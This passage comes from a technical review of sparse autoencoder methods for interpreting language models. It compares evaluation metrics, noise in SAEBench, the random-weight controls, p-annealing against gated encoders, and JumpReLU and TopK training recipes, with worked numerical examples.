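One score is F1, which treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. Suppose a latent fires on 100 inputs, its feature is present on 120, and both happen on 90. Its precision is 90/100 = 0.9 and its recall is 90/120 = 0.75, so F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 0.82. The other score, MCC, pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for a perfect match. A latent that points in the right direction but fires too often gets a high MCC but a low F1.

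When researchers build data from known features, they can change one property at a time and see which methods perform worse. But they have to choose those properties without knowing how many features a language model has or how strongly the features correlate, and their choice can change how the methods rank. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let activation strengths vary far more than usual, F1 fell for every method, but the plain L1 autoencoder matched the true directions better than any other. They are not sure why. The data is also built on the assumption that features are directions, which may not hold for some concepts in real models.

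In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made a harder set of artificial data, with 3,200 features packed into 100 dimensions. They gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while a BatchTopK autoencoder recovered 3 out of 3,200. However, BatchTopK does moderately well on SynthSAEBench.

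With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43 per cent of them, while the other three methods recovered 7 to 9 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so that score did not show the difference in recovery.

### How large a difference has to be

Chanin's audit, published in May 2026, covers the SAEBench metrics meant to measure overall quality. To find out how noisy these metrics are, Chanin scored one trained autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B five times, using a different random seed each time. Since the autoencoder stayed the same, any spread in the scores came from the tests themselves, for instance from the random choice of examples or latents.

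| Test | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
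| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL, intended change only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

Chanin found that sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable test. TPP with 50 deleted latents was among the least reliable, because the smallest difference it can reliably detect is almost as large as the average score.

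The last column comes from a t-test. If a researcher scores two equally good autoencoders once each, and each score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Chanin estimated s from only five scores, so the 95 per cent cut-off is 2.776 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is therefore 2.776 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s.

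For sae-probes with five latents, s is 0.002, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.002, or about 0.008. If one autoencoder scores 0.800 and another 0.805, the researcher cannot yet say which is better. Averaging several scores for each autoencoder lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, the multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 2.3 with three scores each and about 1.5 with five. These thresholds fit the audited autoencoder best, since the standard deviation differed by up to a factor of two between the four autoencoders that Chanin checked.

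This calculation covers only the noise in the evaluation, but a second training run of the same method would also give a different autoencoder. If scores vary across training runs of one method with a standard deviation of 0.005, on top of the 0.002 from the evaluation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.005² + 0.002²)), or about 0.0076. A gap of 0.008 would then be ordinary between two runs of the same method. Repeating the evaluation does not reduce the variation between training runs, so the researcher has to train more autoencoders.

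Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. The variants differed only in the number of nested subsets sampled for the loss at each step, from one to four, so the comparison was purely between training methods. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin worked out how much of the variation came from the variant, how much from the seed and how much from fluctuations during a run.

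The variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only 7 of the 34 metrics. Noise alone would produce a share that large less than once in a thousand times. The seven were the fraction of live latents, three measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's overall score. For sparse probing with one latent, the seed accounted for 71 per cent of the variation and the variant for 5 per cent. These shares are rough because they are based on only three seeds.

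The best variant depended on the metric, even among metrics that could separate the variants. With all three seeds, reconstruction was best with one subset, while sae-probes results with five latents were best with two subsets.

Larger differences are easier to detect. When Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka autoencoders at two values of k, the metrics agreed on the ranking much better than they did for the four Matryoshka variants, with an average correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.08. SAEBench can therefore support a claim that one method is much better than another. It is less suited to showing that two methods are equally good, which is necessary to argue that training can replace a better encoder. A noisy test will often miss a real difference, so someone claiming that two methods are equal should report the smallest gap the test could have detected.

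SCR and TPP have problems beyond noise. Chanin tracked four autoencoders over 1.5 billion tokens of training. TPP measured with 50 or more latents deleted fell during training in all four, and SCR measured with 10 latents deleted fell in two. Longer training might spread a concept over more latents, so the falling scores don't prove that the tests are bad.

The results on artificial data are harder to dismiss. Chanin built an ideal autoencoder whose latents were the true features, yet it scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. TPP scores with 10 deleted latents had almost no correlation with how well latents matched the true directions. Chanin's advice to stop using SCR therefore also applies to TPP. Without these two tests, SAEBench provides less evidence about how well different methods separate concepts.

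### Random weights as a control

A test can give consistent scores and still measure something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A copy with entirely random weights has learned nothing about language.

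Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them, then use each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar. The test can still detect a complete lack of structure, since scores dropped almost to chance when they gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual input vector. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and they note that Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer in 2023.

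This is likely because a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for a single word, such as "file", that is very easy to describe and predict. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that autoencoders learn something from a model's training, not that they learn nothing from it.

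Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly accepted the result but doubted that it is strong evidence against sparse autoencoders. One gave the same explanation about single-token latents. Another reported that interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly a product of the scoring procedure. A quoted remark, apparently by Leo Gao, blames the evaluation methods and predicts that latents from random networks would be of much lower quality. None of these comments contradicts Heap and colleagues' claims.

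In comparisons between encoders or training methods, a method could raise its interpretability score just by learning more single-token latents. Reporting how many different tokens each latent responds to would help reveal this.

Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar control to the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze either the encoder directions or the decoder directions at their random starting values, or let the decoder directions move only a little, and trained the rest as usual. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

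The version whose decoder could move is less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction can meet that condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this decoder had plenty of room to learn real features. The versions with completely fixed directions are a stricter test.

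For a sense of scale, the restricted and fully trained autoencoders differed by 0.03 on sparse probing. That is slightly less than the 0.035 difference Chanin found was needed to tell two autoencoders apart when each is scored once and the probe uses a single latent.

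## Whether a sparsity schedule can replace a gated encoder

In 2024, two groups proposed fixes for shrinkage within a few months of each other. One added a gate to the encoder, and the other kept the ReLU encoder and trained it with p-annealing. Since both methods target the same problem, comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether a training schedule can replace an extra component in the encoder.

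### How p-annealing works

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues replace the L1 penalty with

λ Σ fᵢᵖ

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i and the sum runs over all latents. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 the sum approaches the number of active latents.

The training runs used 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 36,600 steps. The sparsity penalty's exponent, p, stayed at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then fell linearly to 0.2 at the end of training, passing 0.6 at about step 23,300. The schedule stops above 0 because at p = 0 the penalty would only count the active features, which provides no gradient.

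Training at p = 0.2 from the start can fail because the penalty is not convex and gradient descent can get stuck, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues saw in early experiments. In the earlier example of a single latent, the correct activation is 5, and at p = 1 with λ = 1 the latent settles at 4.5. If its activation is only 0.01 early in training, the reconstruction error pushes it up with a force of 2 × (5 − 0.01), or about 10, and the L1 penalty pushes it down with a force of 1, so the activation grows. With p = 0.2 and λ = 3.3, the penalty is about as large as before for an activation near 5, but the downward force is λp·fᵖ⁻¹, which is about 26 at f = 0.01. The activation falls to zero, although the loss there is 25 and the loss near the correct value is less than 5. Starting the schedule at p = 1 lets useful latents grow large before the penalty becomes strong enough to push small activations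 to zero.

Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so λ has to change with it. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues keep the activations from the most recent batches in a queue and, whenever p changes, set

new λ = old λ × (Σ fᵢᵖ with the old p) / (Σ fᵢᵖ with the new p),

with both sums taken over the queue. Suppose the queue holds the activations 4, 1 and 0.25, and p drops from 1 to 0.5 in one go. The first sum is 5.25 and the second is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so λ rises by half and the total penalty stays the same. When they kept λ constant instead, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the result was worse than using one value of p throughout. That is what one would expect if most activations were below 1. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 to the sum at p = 1 but 0.63 at p = 0.2.

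With the rescaling, annealing also reduces shrinkage. A penalty of P = λfᵖ on one latent has slope pP/f. With P held constant and f changing only a little, the slope falls roughly in proportion to p. Shrinkage is half the slope, so it falls from 0.5 at p = 1 to about 0.1 at p = 0.2, and the latent ends up at roughly 4.9 instead of 4.5.

Annealing affects weak latents differently. If the example includes a second latent, at right angles to the first and with a correct activation of 1, the L1 penalty shrinks that activation to 0.5. As p falls, the penalty pushes small activations toward zero more strongly. By p = 0.7, this push exceeds the pull of the reconstruction error at every positive value, so the second latent switches off on this input. In this simplified case, annealing works somewhat like a threshold, restoring strong activations and deleting weak ones. Deleting a weak activation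 helps if it is a false positive but does harm if it is real.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same idea outside sparse autoencoders. It breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations, and it lowers p from 2 to 0.4 over the whole run, also because higher values are easier to optimize.

### What the gate does in training

The Gated encoder decides which latents are active with one set of values, u = Gx + g, and measures how strongly they fire with another. The decision is a step function, which passes no gradient back, so an L1 penalty on its output would teach the gate nothing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this with a loss of three terms:

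Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(u)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The first loss term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's values before the step function. The third is an auxiliary loss on x̂′, the reconstruction the decoder would produce from ReLU(u) alone. This loss forces the gate's values to carry information about the input, since otherwise the penalty could push them all to zero. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate without changing the decoder's directions.

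In the one-latent example, the gate's value settles at 4.5 because of the same trade-off as before. But the gate only has to be positive to switch the latent on. The magnitude comes from the other path, which has no penalty of its own, so it can reach 5. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms that the gate penalty gives no gradient to the scale and bias that only set magnitudes. The magnitude is still not fully protected from the penalty, because the two paths share their directions in the recommended version, and the penalty affects those directions.

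The auxiliary term also accounts for the extra computation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues put the increase at 50 per cent per training step, because the decoder has to run twice. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues cite them for the same increase at inference too, but it applies there only if the Gated encoder has separate matrices for its two paths, as it does in Karvonen, Wright and colleagues' formulation.

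According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a gated encoder usually adds much less than 50 per cent to training time, because much of a run is spent generating activations with the language model or reading them from disk. Using p-annealing instead saves at most about a third of the autoencoder's own arithmetic during training and none afterwards.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU autoencoders 50 per cent more latents to compensate for the gated encoder's extra computation. The Gated autoencoders still reconstructed better at a given L0 at nearly every site tested in three language models, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. It is less clear whether people find their latents easier to understand. In a blinded study with 342 ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, which was not statistically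 significant (p = 0.06). The reconstruction results were enough to make Gated autoencoders what *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as a common baseline.

### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested their schedule on two small language models trained to continue game records, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Both have eight layers and 512-dimensional activation vectors. The models' only input is lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the board position from their activations. Unlike with ordinary text, the researchers therefore had a long list of facts that the models very probably represent and that a short program can check, such as whether there is a knight on f3.

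They trained autoencoders on the residual stream after layer 6, with widths of 4,096 and 8,192, and scored them with two new metrics. Coverage is the F1 score of the single latent that best detects each fact on the list, averaged over the facts. Board reconstruction, which is more lenient, starts by selecting latents that, when active, indicate a fact that holds at least 95 per cent of the time. It then uses those latents together to predict the position in new games, and scores the prediction.

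A latent that fires only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 can be useful for board reconstruction even if it adds little to coverage. It is always right about the knight, but if it fires on only a fifth of the boards with a knight there, its F1 score for that fact is 0.33. In reconstruction, other latents can identify the knight on the remaining boards. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction for chess, and 0.52 and 0.95 for Othello. Linear probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 in all four cases.

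The researchers used a crossed design, which is rare in this literature, training both ReLU and Gated encoders with a constant L1 penalty and with annealing. In the Gated encoder, annealing applies to the penalty on the gate. The annealed ReLU autoencoders consistently beat those with a constant penalty and had coverage comparable to that of Gated autoencoders without annealing. Combining annealing and gating improved loss recovered by about the same amount as either one alone. This is the expected result if both fix the same fault, since fixing two separate faults should have given gains that add up.

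Gating and annealing also reduced shrinkage by similar amounts compared with the constant penalty. Shrinkage is measured by γ, which compares the size of the reconstructions with the size that would minimize the error. A value of 1 means no bias, and an activation of 4.5 that should be 5 gives γ = 0.9. But the amount of shrinkage differed between the games, with γ about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. If chess autoencoders had so little shrinkage to begin with, similar results in chess are weak evidence that the two methods correct it equally well.

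Gated autoencoders also reached a higher loss recovered than annealed ReLU ones in the chess results, even where coverage was the same. Elsewhere in the paper, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues describe the two as close on the standard measures, with annealing clearly ahead on the new ones. Which method does better therefore depends on the measure, and the paper's summary that they are "on par" leaves out some real differences.

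The encoders are also harder to compare because their losses differ. As the paper writes them, the ReLU autoencoder's loss uses the length of the error vector, while the Gated autoencoder's uses its square. These losses treat large errors differently, so the encoders were not trained in quite the same way even without annealing. This does not affect the comparison between annealed and constant penalties on the same encoder, which is the more reliable of the two comparisons.

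### Correcting shrinkage after training

If shrinkage were the only difference between ReLU and Gated autoencoders, an even simpler remedy than a schedule would be to train with the L1 penalty as usual and scale the activations back up at the end. Wright and Sharkey (2024) tried this in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on all six layers of Pythia-70M, and in five of the layers the reconstructions were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the original vectors.

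Their fix adds one scaling factor per latent between the encoder and the decoder, then continues training without a sparsity penalty. The encoder has to stay frozen, because when they trained it without the penalty, the number of active latents rose sharply. Training only the scaling factors reduced the squared error by 6 per cent. Running the language model on reconstructions raises its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the scaling factors removed 16 per cent of that increase. Training the decoder too brought these figures to 9 and 24 per cent. The fix takes little compute and leaves L0 unchanged, but over 90 per cent of the squared error remained.

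The simple theory of shrinkage was also only partly right. In the one-latent example, the latent loses the same amount of activation however often it fires. Wright and Sharkey expected the same in real autoencoders, but latents that fired more often needed more scaling up (a correlation of 0.79 between the scaling factor and the logarithm of frequency). The relationship remained among latents with similar activation strengths. They suspect that noise from interfering features also lowers activations, but this noise should affect rare latents most, and a decoder-side fix can't correct it.

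Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test against the Gated encoder, using the activations of a one-layer language model. They froze a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned only a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. This gave it the same architecture as a Gated autoencoder and removed the shrinkage. But loss recovered improved only a little, and remained far below that of autoencoders trained as Gated from the start.

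That result counts against a simple version of either view. Shrinkage explains only a small part of the Gated encoder's advantage, but the Gated architecture isn't enough to produce that advantage either, because the patched autoencoder had the same architecture and still did worse. It lacked directions learned under the Gated loss, so most of the gap in this comparison came from training.

Three further variations support the same conclusion. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary loss train the decoder as well, performance dropped, so it matters which weights the penalty affects. Removing the separate scale for magnitudes also hurt performance slightly. Giving the gate and the magnitude path entirely separate directions makes the encoder more flexible and requires 50% more compute to run, but it made the results slightly worse, so the improvement did not come from the encoder's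 extra freedom.

They also compared the decoders alone by replacing both kinds of encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a good sparse code for each input. Gated decoders were slightly better at most levels of sparsity, but the best ReLU decoder was comparable to the best Gated one. That ReLU decoder came from an autoencoder trained with a weak L1 penalty, which had an L0 of about 99. ReLU autoencoders trained with a stronger penalty often had worse decoders, even when the search used only a few latents per input. A strong L1 penalty apparently damages the decoder directions as well as the activations.

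P-annealing could still help even though rescaling fails. Rescaling comes after the directions have been damaged, while annealing weakens the penalty's push on strong activations as the directions are still changing, so it could in principle prevent or undo some of the damage. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a newer method based on a similar principle. It starts with a uniform L1 penalty and later gives each latent its own penalty weight, which is lower for latents with strong average activations. The weight cannot fall below a set minimum, such as 0.1, at which the one-latent example would lose 0.05 instead of 0.5.

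### What a better penalty cannot change

A sparsity schedule changes which weights a ReLU encoder learns, but the finished encoder is still a ReLU encoder. An early version of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes an example of why this could matter even without shrinkage. In the example, a feature is present half the time. When it is absent, interference from other features makes the encoder's reading vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the reading varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

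A gate or threshold at 1 rejects 84 per cent of the readings without the feature, keeps 98 per cent of those with it, and passes the kept readings on unchanged. A ReLU encoder can make the same selection with a bias of −1, but then every kept reading comes out 1 too low. Doubling the decoder direction corrects the average, since a reading of 2 becomes 1 and then 2 again, but a reading of 1.5 comes out as 1 and one of 2.5 as 3. No choice of penalty can remove this error, because a ReLU's output cannot jump from zero straight to a high value.

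How much this matters in practice depends on how often real features resemble the example. If readings with and without a feature are far apart, a small bias is enough and the error is small. If they overlap heavily, a threshold also misclassifies many of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also point out that deleting the many weak activations of a ReLU autoencoder when running it gives some of the benefit. This needs no new training, but it adds a threshold to the finished encoder, so it counts as architecture by the definition used here.

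### p-annealing on language models

The board-game models are tiny, and their autoencoders had to find unusually well-defined facts. Annealing tied with gating on those models, but it has not matched gating's reconstruction on language models. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained both types of autoencoder with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and the Gated autoencoders had the higher loss recovered. At L0 values below 100, annealed ReLU came sixth of seven methods, ahead only of ReLU with a constant penalty. Adam Karvonen is a lead author of both SAEBench and the board-game study, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the poor result.

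The order reversed on absorption, where the annealed autoencoders consistently did better than the Gated ones. A difference in absorption matters more than a small difference in reconstruction for some purposes, such as using a latent as a detector, which requires it to fire reliably. The result also means that training, and not only the encoder, held back the constant-penalty ReLU autoencoders, which did worst on absorption.

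A third comparison favours annealing, but it is weaker evidence. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) introduces an interpretability test that needs no language model as a judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of stories written by GPT-4.1, each pair giving contrasting accounts of one subject. For each pair, the test averages each latent's activation over each story. It then takes the largest difference between the two stories for any latent, and the largest departure of any latent from its usual level across all the stories. The score is the sum of these two numbers minus a term for sparsity. Among 36 autoencoders of six types, all with 65,000 latents and trained on Gemma 2 2B, TopK and annealed ReLU scored highest, above Gated.

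Gulko and colleagues cite the close match with SAEBench as support for their test. The two agree on which of two autoencoders is more interpretable 77 per cent of the time, but Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of the sparsity term to maximize that agreement, using a set of autoencoders that included the 36. The ranking therefore can't count as independent confirmation. The score also depends on whichever latent reacts most to each pair in the test, so an autoencoder with a few excellent latents and thousands of poor ones could do well.

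In the most recent test, Brzozowski and Chung trained annealed ReLU autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, using three seeds, and found that about 27 per cent of the latents, or some 1,100, were dead. They give a figure of about 20 per cent for standard ReLU autoencoders of this width, so annealing does not seem to help with dead latents and may make the problem worse. A plausible reason is that, at low p, the penalty pushes harder on an activation as the activation shrinks, which could drive a weakly firing latent to zero on every input.

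When Brzozowski and Chung combined annealing with aligned training, their constraint on the encoder weights, nearly all the latents remained active. The combination explained more variance than annealing alone at most sparsity levels, although annealing alone had slightly higher loss recovered at the sparsest settings. Both methods produce an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, so at least some of annealing's shortfall is also due to training, and the earlier results for annealed ReLU should not be taken as the best a ReLU encoder can do.

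### How far the substitution holds

A schedule can almost fully replace the gate for reducing shrinkage. The calculation with one latent predicts this, and the measurements on both board games are consistent with it. There is also a good case for replacing the gate when detecting known facts, since annealed ReLU matched Gated on coverage and later did better on absorption. For reconstruction on language models, a schedule does not fully replace the gate, at least with the 2024 version. The threshold example predicts the direction of the gap in SAEBench, but dead latents and an imperfectly tuned schedule would also produce a gap in that direction.

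To separate these explanations, an experiment on a language model would need to train ReLU and Gated encoders, each with constant and annealed penalties, and have few dead latents in all four groups. Brzozowski and Chung's test had no Gated encoder, and SAEBench had no Gated encoder trained with an annealed penalty. If the gap remained, it would be reasonable to attribute it to the missing threshold.

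Avoiding the gate has little practical benefit, since it adds almost no overhead to a trained autoencoder, and researchers who wanted better reconstruction could soon also use the JumpReLU encoder.

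## Whether training recipes explain the gains of threshold and top-k encoders

In 2024, OpenAI found that the TopK encoder gave better reconstruction than earlier encoders at the same L0, and Google DeepMind found the same for the JumpReLU encoder. But each encoder also came with its own training method, which could explain some of the gain. JumpReLU is useful for checking this because researchers have trained it with two quite different recipes.

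### What the 2024 papers compared

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on GPT-2 small. At equal L0, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and about the same error as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew as the autoencoders got wider. The researchers also ran the language model on reconstructions from autoencoders with 131,072 latents. The model performed better with TopK's reconstructions than with ReLU's or Gated's, even when TopK and Gated had the same squared error. This suggests that TopK's errors fall in directions that affect the model's output less.

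The ReLU baseline was fairly well tuned. Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates, five L1 penalty strengths and two intervals for reinitializing dead latents, and they trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. For gated autoencoders, they tried three learning rates and five penalty strengths, and trained for six passes. The baselines had about as few dead latents as TopK, or fewer. Neither a bad learning rate nor dead latents are therefore likely to explain ReLU's higher error.

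However, all of this tuning used only one training method, a constant L1 penalty. In the GPT-4 experiments, the penalty grew to full strength over the first 5 per cent of training. TopK still damaged GPT-4's predictions less at a given squared error, though Gao and colleagues are less confident in those runs.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, compared TopK and ReLU encoders on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the other settings the same. TopK explained at least as much variance with about 50 active latents as ReLU did with about 150. But the shared settings may have suited TopK better than ReLU.

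The two encoders seem to have learned similar latents. He et al. had GPT-4o rate how consistent the strongest activating examples were for 768 latents, and the ratings did not differ significantly between encoders. The decoder directions of the two autoencoders also matched far better than chance. But ratings based on the strongest examples don't measure whether an encoder removes weak, spurious activations, which a threshold or top-k rule should do. Gao et al. provide some evidence on this by describing latents with simple text patterns. The patterns accounted for over 1.5 times as large a share of activations in TopK autoencoders as in ReLU ones, with only slightly more false positives.

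The evidence that JumpReLU beats ReLU is less direct. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on nine sites in Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU beat Gated on reconstruction and at least matched TopK, but the researchers trained no ReLU autoencoder. The claim that JumpReLU beats ReLU therefore relied on earlier experiments in which Gated had beaten ReLU.

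JumpReLU and TopK also had more latents that fired on over 10 per cent of tokens, though at most about 80 per autoencoder. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret. In 405 human ratings, latents from the three encoders seemed about equally interpretable.

*AbsTopK* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to credit the encoder. Suppose the encoder computes a value p for some latent, and the activation z should minimize

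½(z − p)² + penalty,

where z can't be negative. If the penalty is μz, as with L1, the best choice is p − μ, or zero when that is negative. This is a ReLU with a bias of −μ. If the penalty is a fixed charge μ for any active latent, as with L0, the best choice is to leave p unchanged when it exceeds √(2μ) and otherwise output zero. This is a JumpReLU. With μ = 0.5, a value of 3 becomes 2.5 under the L1 penalty and stays at 3 under the L0 penalty. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.3 under L1 and 0 under L0. TopK also corresponds to an L0 penalty.

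On this account, choosing an activation function amounts to choosing a penalty, and ReLU implies the penalty that causes shrinkage. But the argument covers only one step of a calculation with fixed decoder directions, and the quality of those directions depends on training.

### How the encoders rank in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained each of these encoders on 500 million tokens. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, annealed ReLU and ReLU with a constant penalty. ReLU also came last on RAVEL but did about as well as the others on unlearning.

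This supports the 2024 finding that threshold and top-k encoders reconstruct better than ReLU. However, JumpReLU did worse than TopK, whereas in DeepMind's experiments it did at least as well. Training length could explain the reversal, since DeepMind trained for 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Karvonen and colleagues, but the two studies also used different models and widths. On artificial data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found JumpReLU and BatchTopK roughly equal.

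### How a threshold learns

A JumpReLU encoder learns a threshold θ for each latent, but because the threshold acts as a step, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere on any single input. The average loss over many inputs does change with θ. If θ rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the latent stops firing on the few inputs where its pre-activation lies between the two.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out how the average loss changes as the threshold rises:

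slope = (E − λ) × q

Here λ is the penalty for each active latent. The density q measures how often the latent's value lands at the threshold. E is how much the squared error would rise, on average, if the latent stopped firing on those inputs. When E is smaller than λ, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold.

For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a decoder direction of length one and λ = 0.2, deleting a correct activation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error, and deleting a false one removes 0.25. If four in five of the activations at the threshold are correct, E is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. This is less than λ, so the threshold rises. If all of them are correct, E is 0.25 and the threshold falls.

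Training estimates this slope with a straight-through estimator. The autoencoder computes its output with the real step function, but the gradient calculation treats the step as a short ramp of width ε centred on the threshold. Only inputs whose values fall on the ramp affect the threshold. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with ε = 0.1, 20 values on the ramp would give an estimated density of 20 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.2. In the first case above, the slope would then be (0.15 − 0.2) × 0.2 = −0.01.

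The width of the ramp is a compromise between noise and bias. A narrow ramp makes the estimate noisy because it catches few inputs, while a wide one biases the estimate by including inputs farther from the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several shapes other than a straight ramp and found that shape made little difference.

In DeepMind's recipe, the penalty adjusts only the thresholds. The other weights learn purely from the reconstruction error, as they do with TopK. The method can also aim for a chosen L0, by replacing the penalty with

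λ × (L0 / target − 1)².

With a target of 80 and a current L0 of 100, this penalty is 0.0625λ. In DeepMind's tests, the autoencoders ended up close to their target L0 and reconstructed about as well as before. So researchers can choose L0 in advance without a top-k encoder.

### Two recipes for one encoder

In January 2025, Anthropic published another recipe for the JumpReLU encoder in a set of informal research updates. It also uses a straight-through estimator, but differs in most other respects:

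| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ × number of active latents | λ × sum of tanh(4 × activation) |
| What the penalty adjusts | thresholds | all parameters |
| Width of the ramp | 0.001, with activation vectors scaled to a typical length of 1 | 2, with activation vectors scaled to a typical length of √n, where n is the number of entries |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | rises over the first 40 million tokens | rises from zero over the whole run |
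| Learning rate | 0.00007 after a short warm-up | 0.0002 by default, falling to zero over the last fifth of training |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 32,768 |

The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so Anthropic's penalty is a smooth approximation to counting active latents. The penalty is 0.38 for an activation of 0.1, 0.96 for one of 0.5 and almost 1 for one of 5. (Anthropic first multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column.) The penalty therefore puts almost no pressure on strong activations to shrink, but a lot on weak ones. Because tanh has a slope at weak activations, training can reduce the penalty by changing the encoder weights as well as the threshold.

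Anthropic's ramp is also much wider relative to the data. Activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so Anthropic's method would scale them to a typical length of 48. A ramp of width 2 is about 4 per cent of that length, compared with 0.1 per cent in DeepMind's recipe.

David Chanin has trained JumpReLU autoencoders with both DeepMind's and Anthropic's recipes. In Chanin's experience, DeepMind's recipe needs about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely falls and a stronger penalty seems to have no effect, so the run looks broken. Chanin never got that recipe to work on a toy model. Anthropic's recipe needs far fewer tokens and also works on toy models, and L0 responds to the penalty much as it does in an ordinary L1 autoencoder.

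If this is typical, the JumpReLU autoencoders in SAEBench were probably undertrained. Karvonen and colleagues cite the DeepMind paper for their JumpReLU method but stopped training at 500 million tokens. Undertraining could at least partly explain why JumpReLU ranked behind TopK.

But Chanin's experience doesn't isolate the effect of any one component, because the recipes differ in everything in the table. Anthropic also adds a small loss on inactive latents and special starting biases to keep latents alive, and it acknowledges that it did not extensively test its choices separately.

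DeepMind's researchers found that passing extra gradients to the other parameters worked less well than passing them only to the thresholds. Passing these gradients to more parameters is therefore probably not enough by itself to explain why Anthropic's recipe is easier to use. It may help only in combination with the tanh penalty or the wider ramp.

The long rise in the sparsity coefficient doesn't seem essential either. For *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso followed Anthropic's recipe on Gemma 2 2B but raised the coefficient over only the first 100 million of 1 billion tokens. They also left out the learning rate decay. The resulting autoencoders behaved much like BatchTopK ones at low L0 and did better on sparse probing at high L0.

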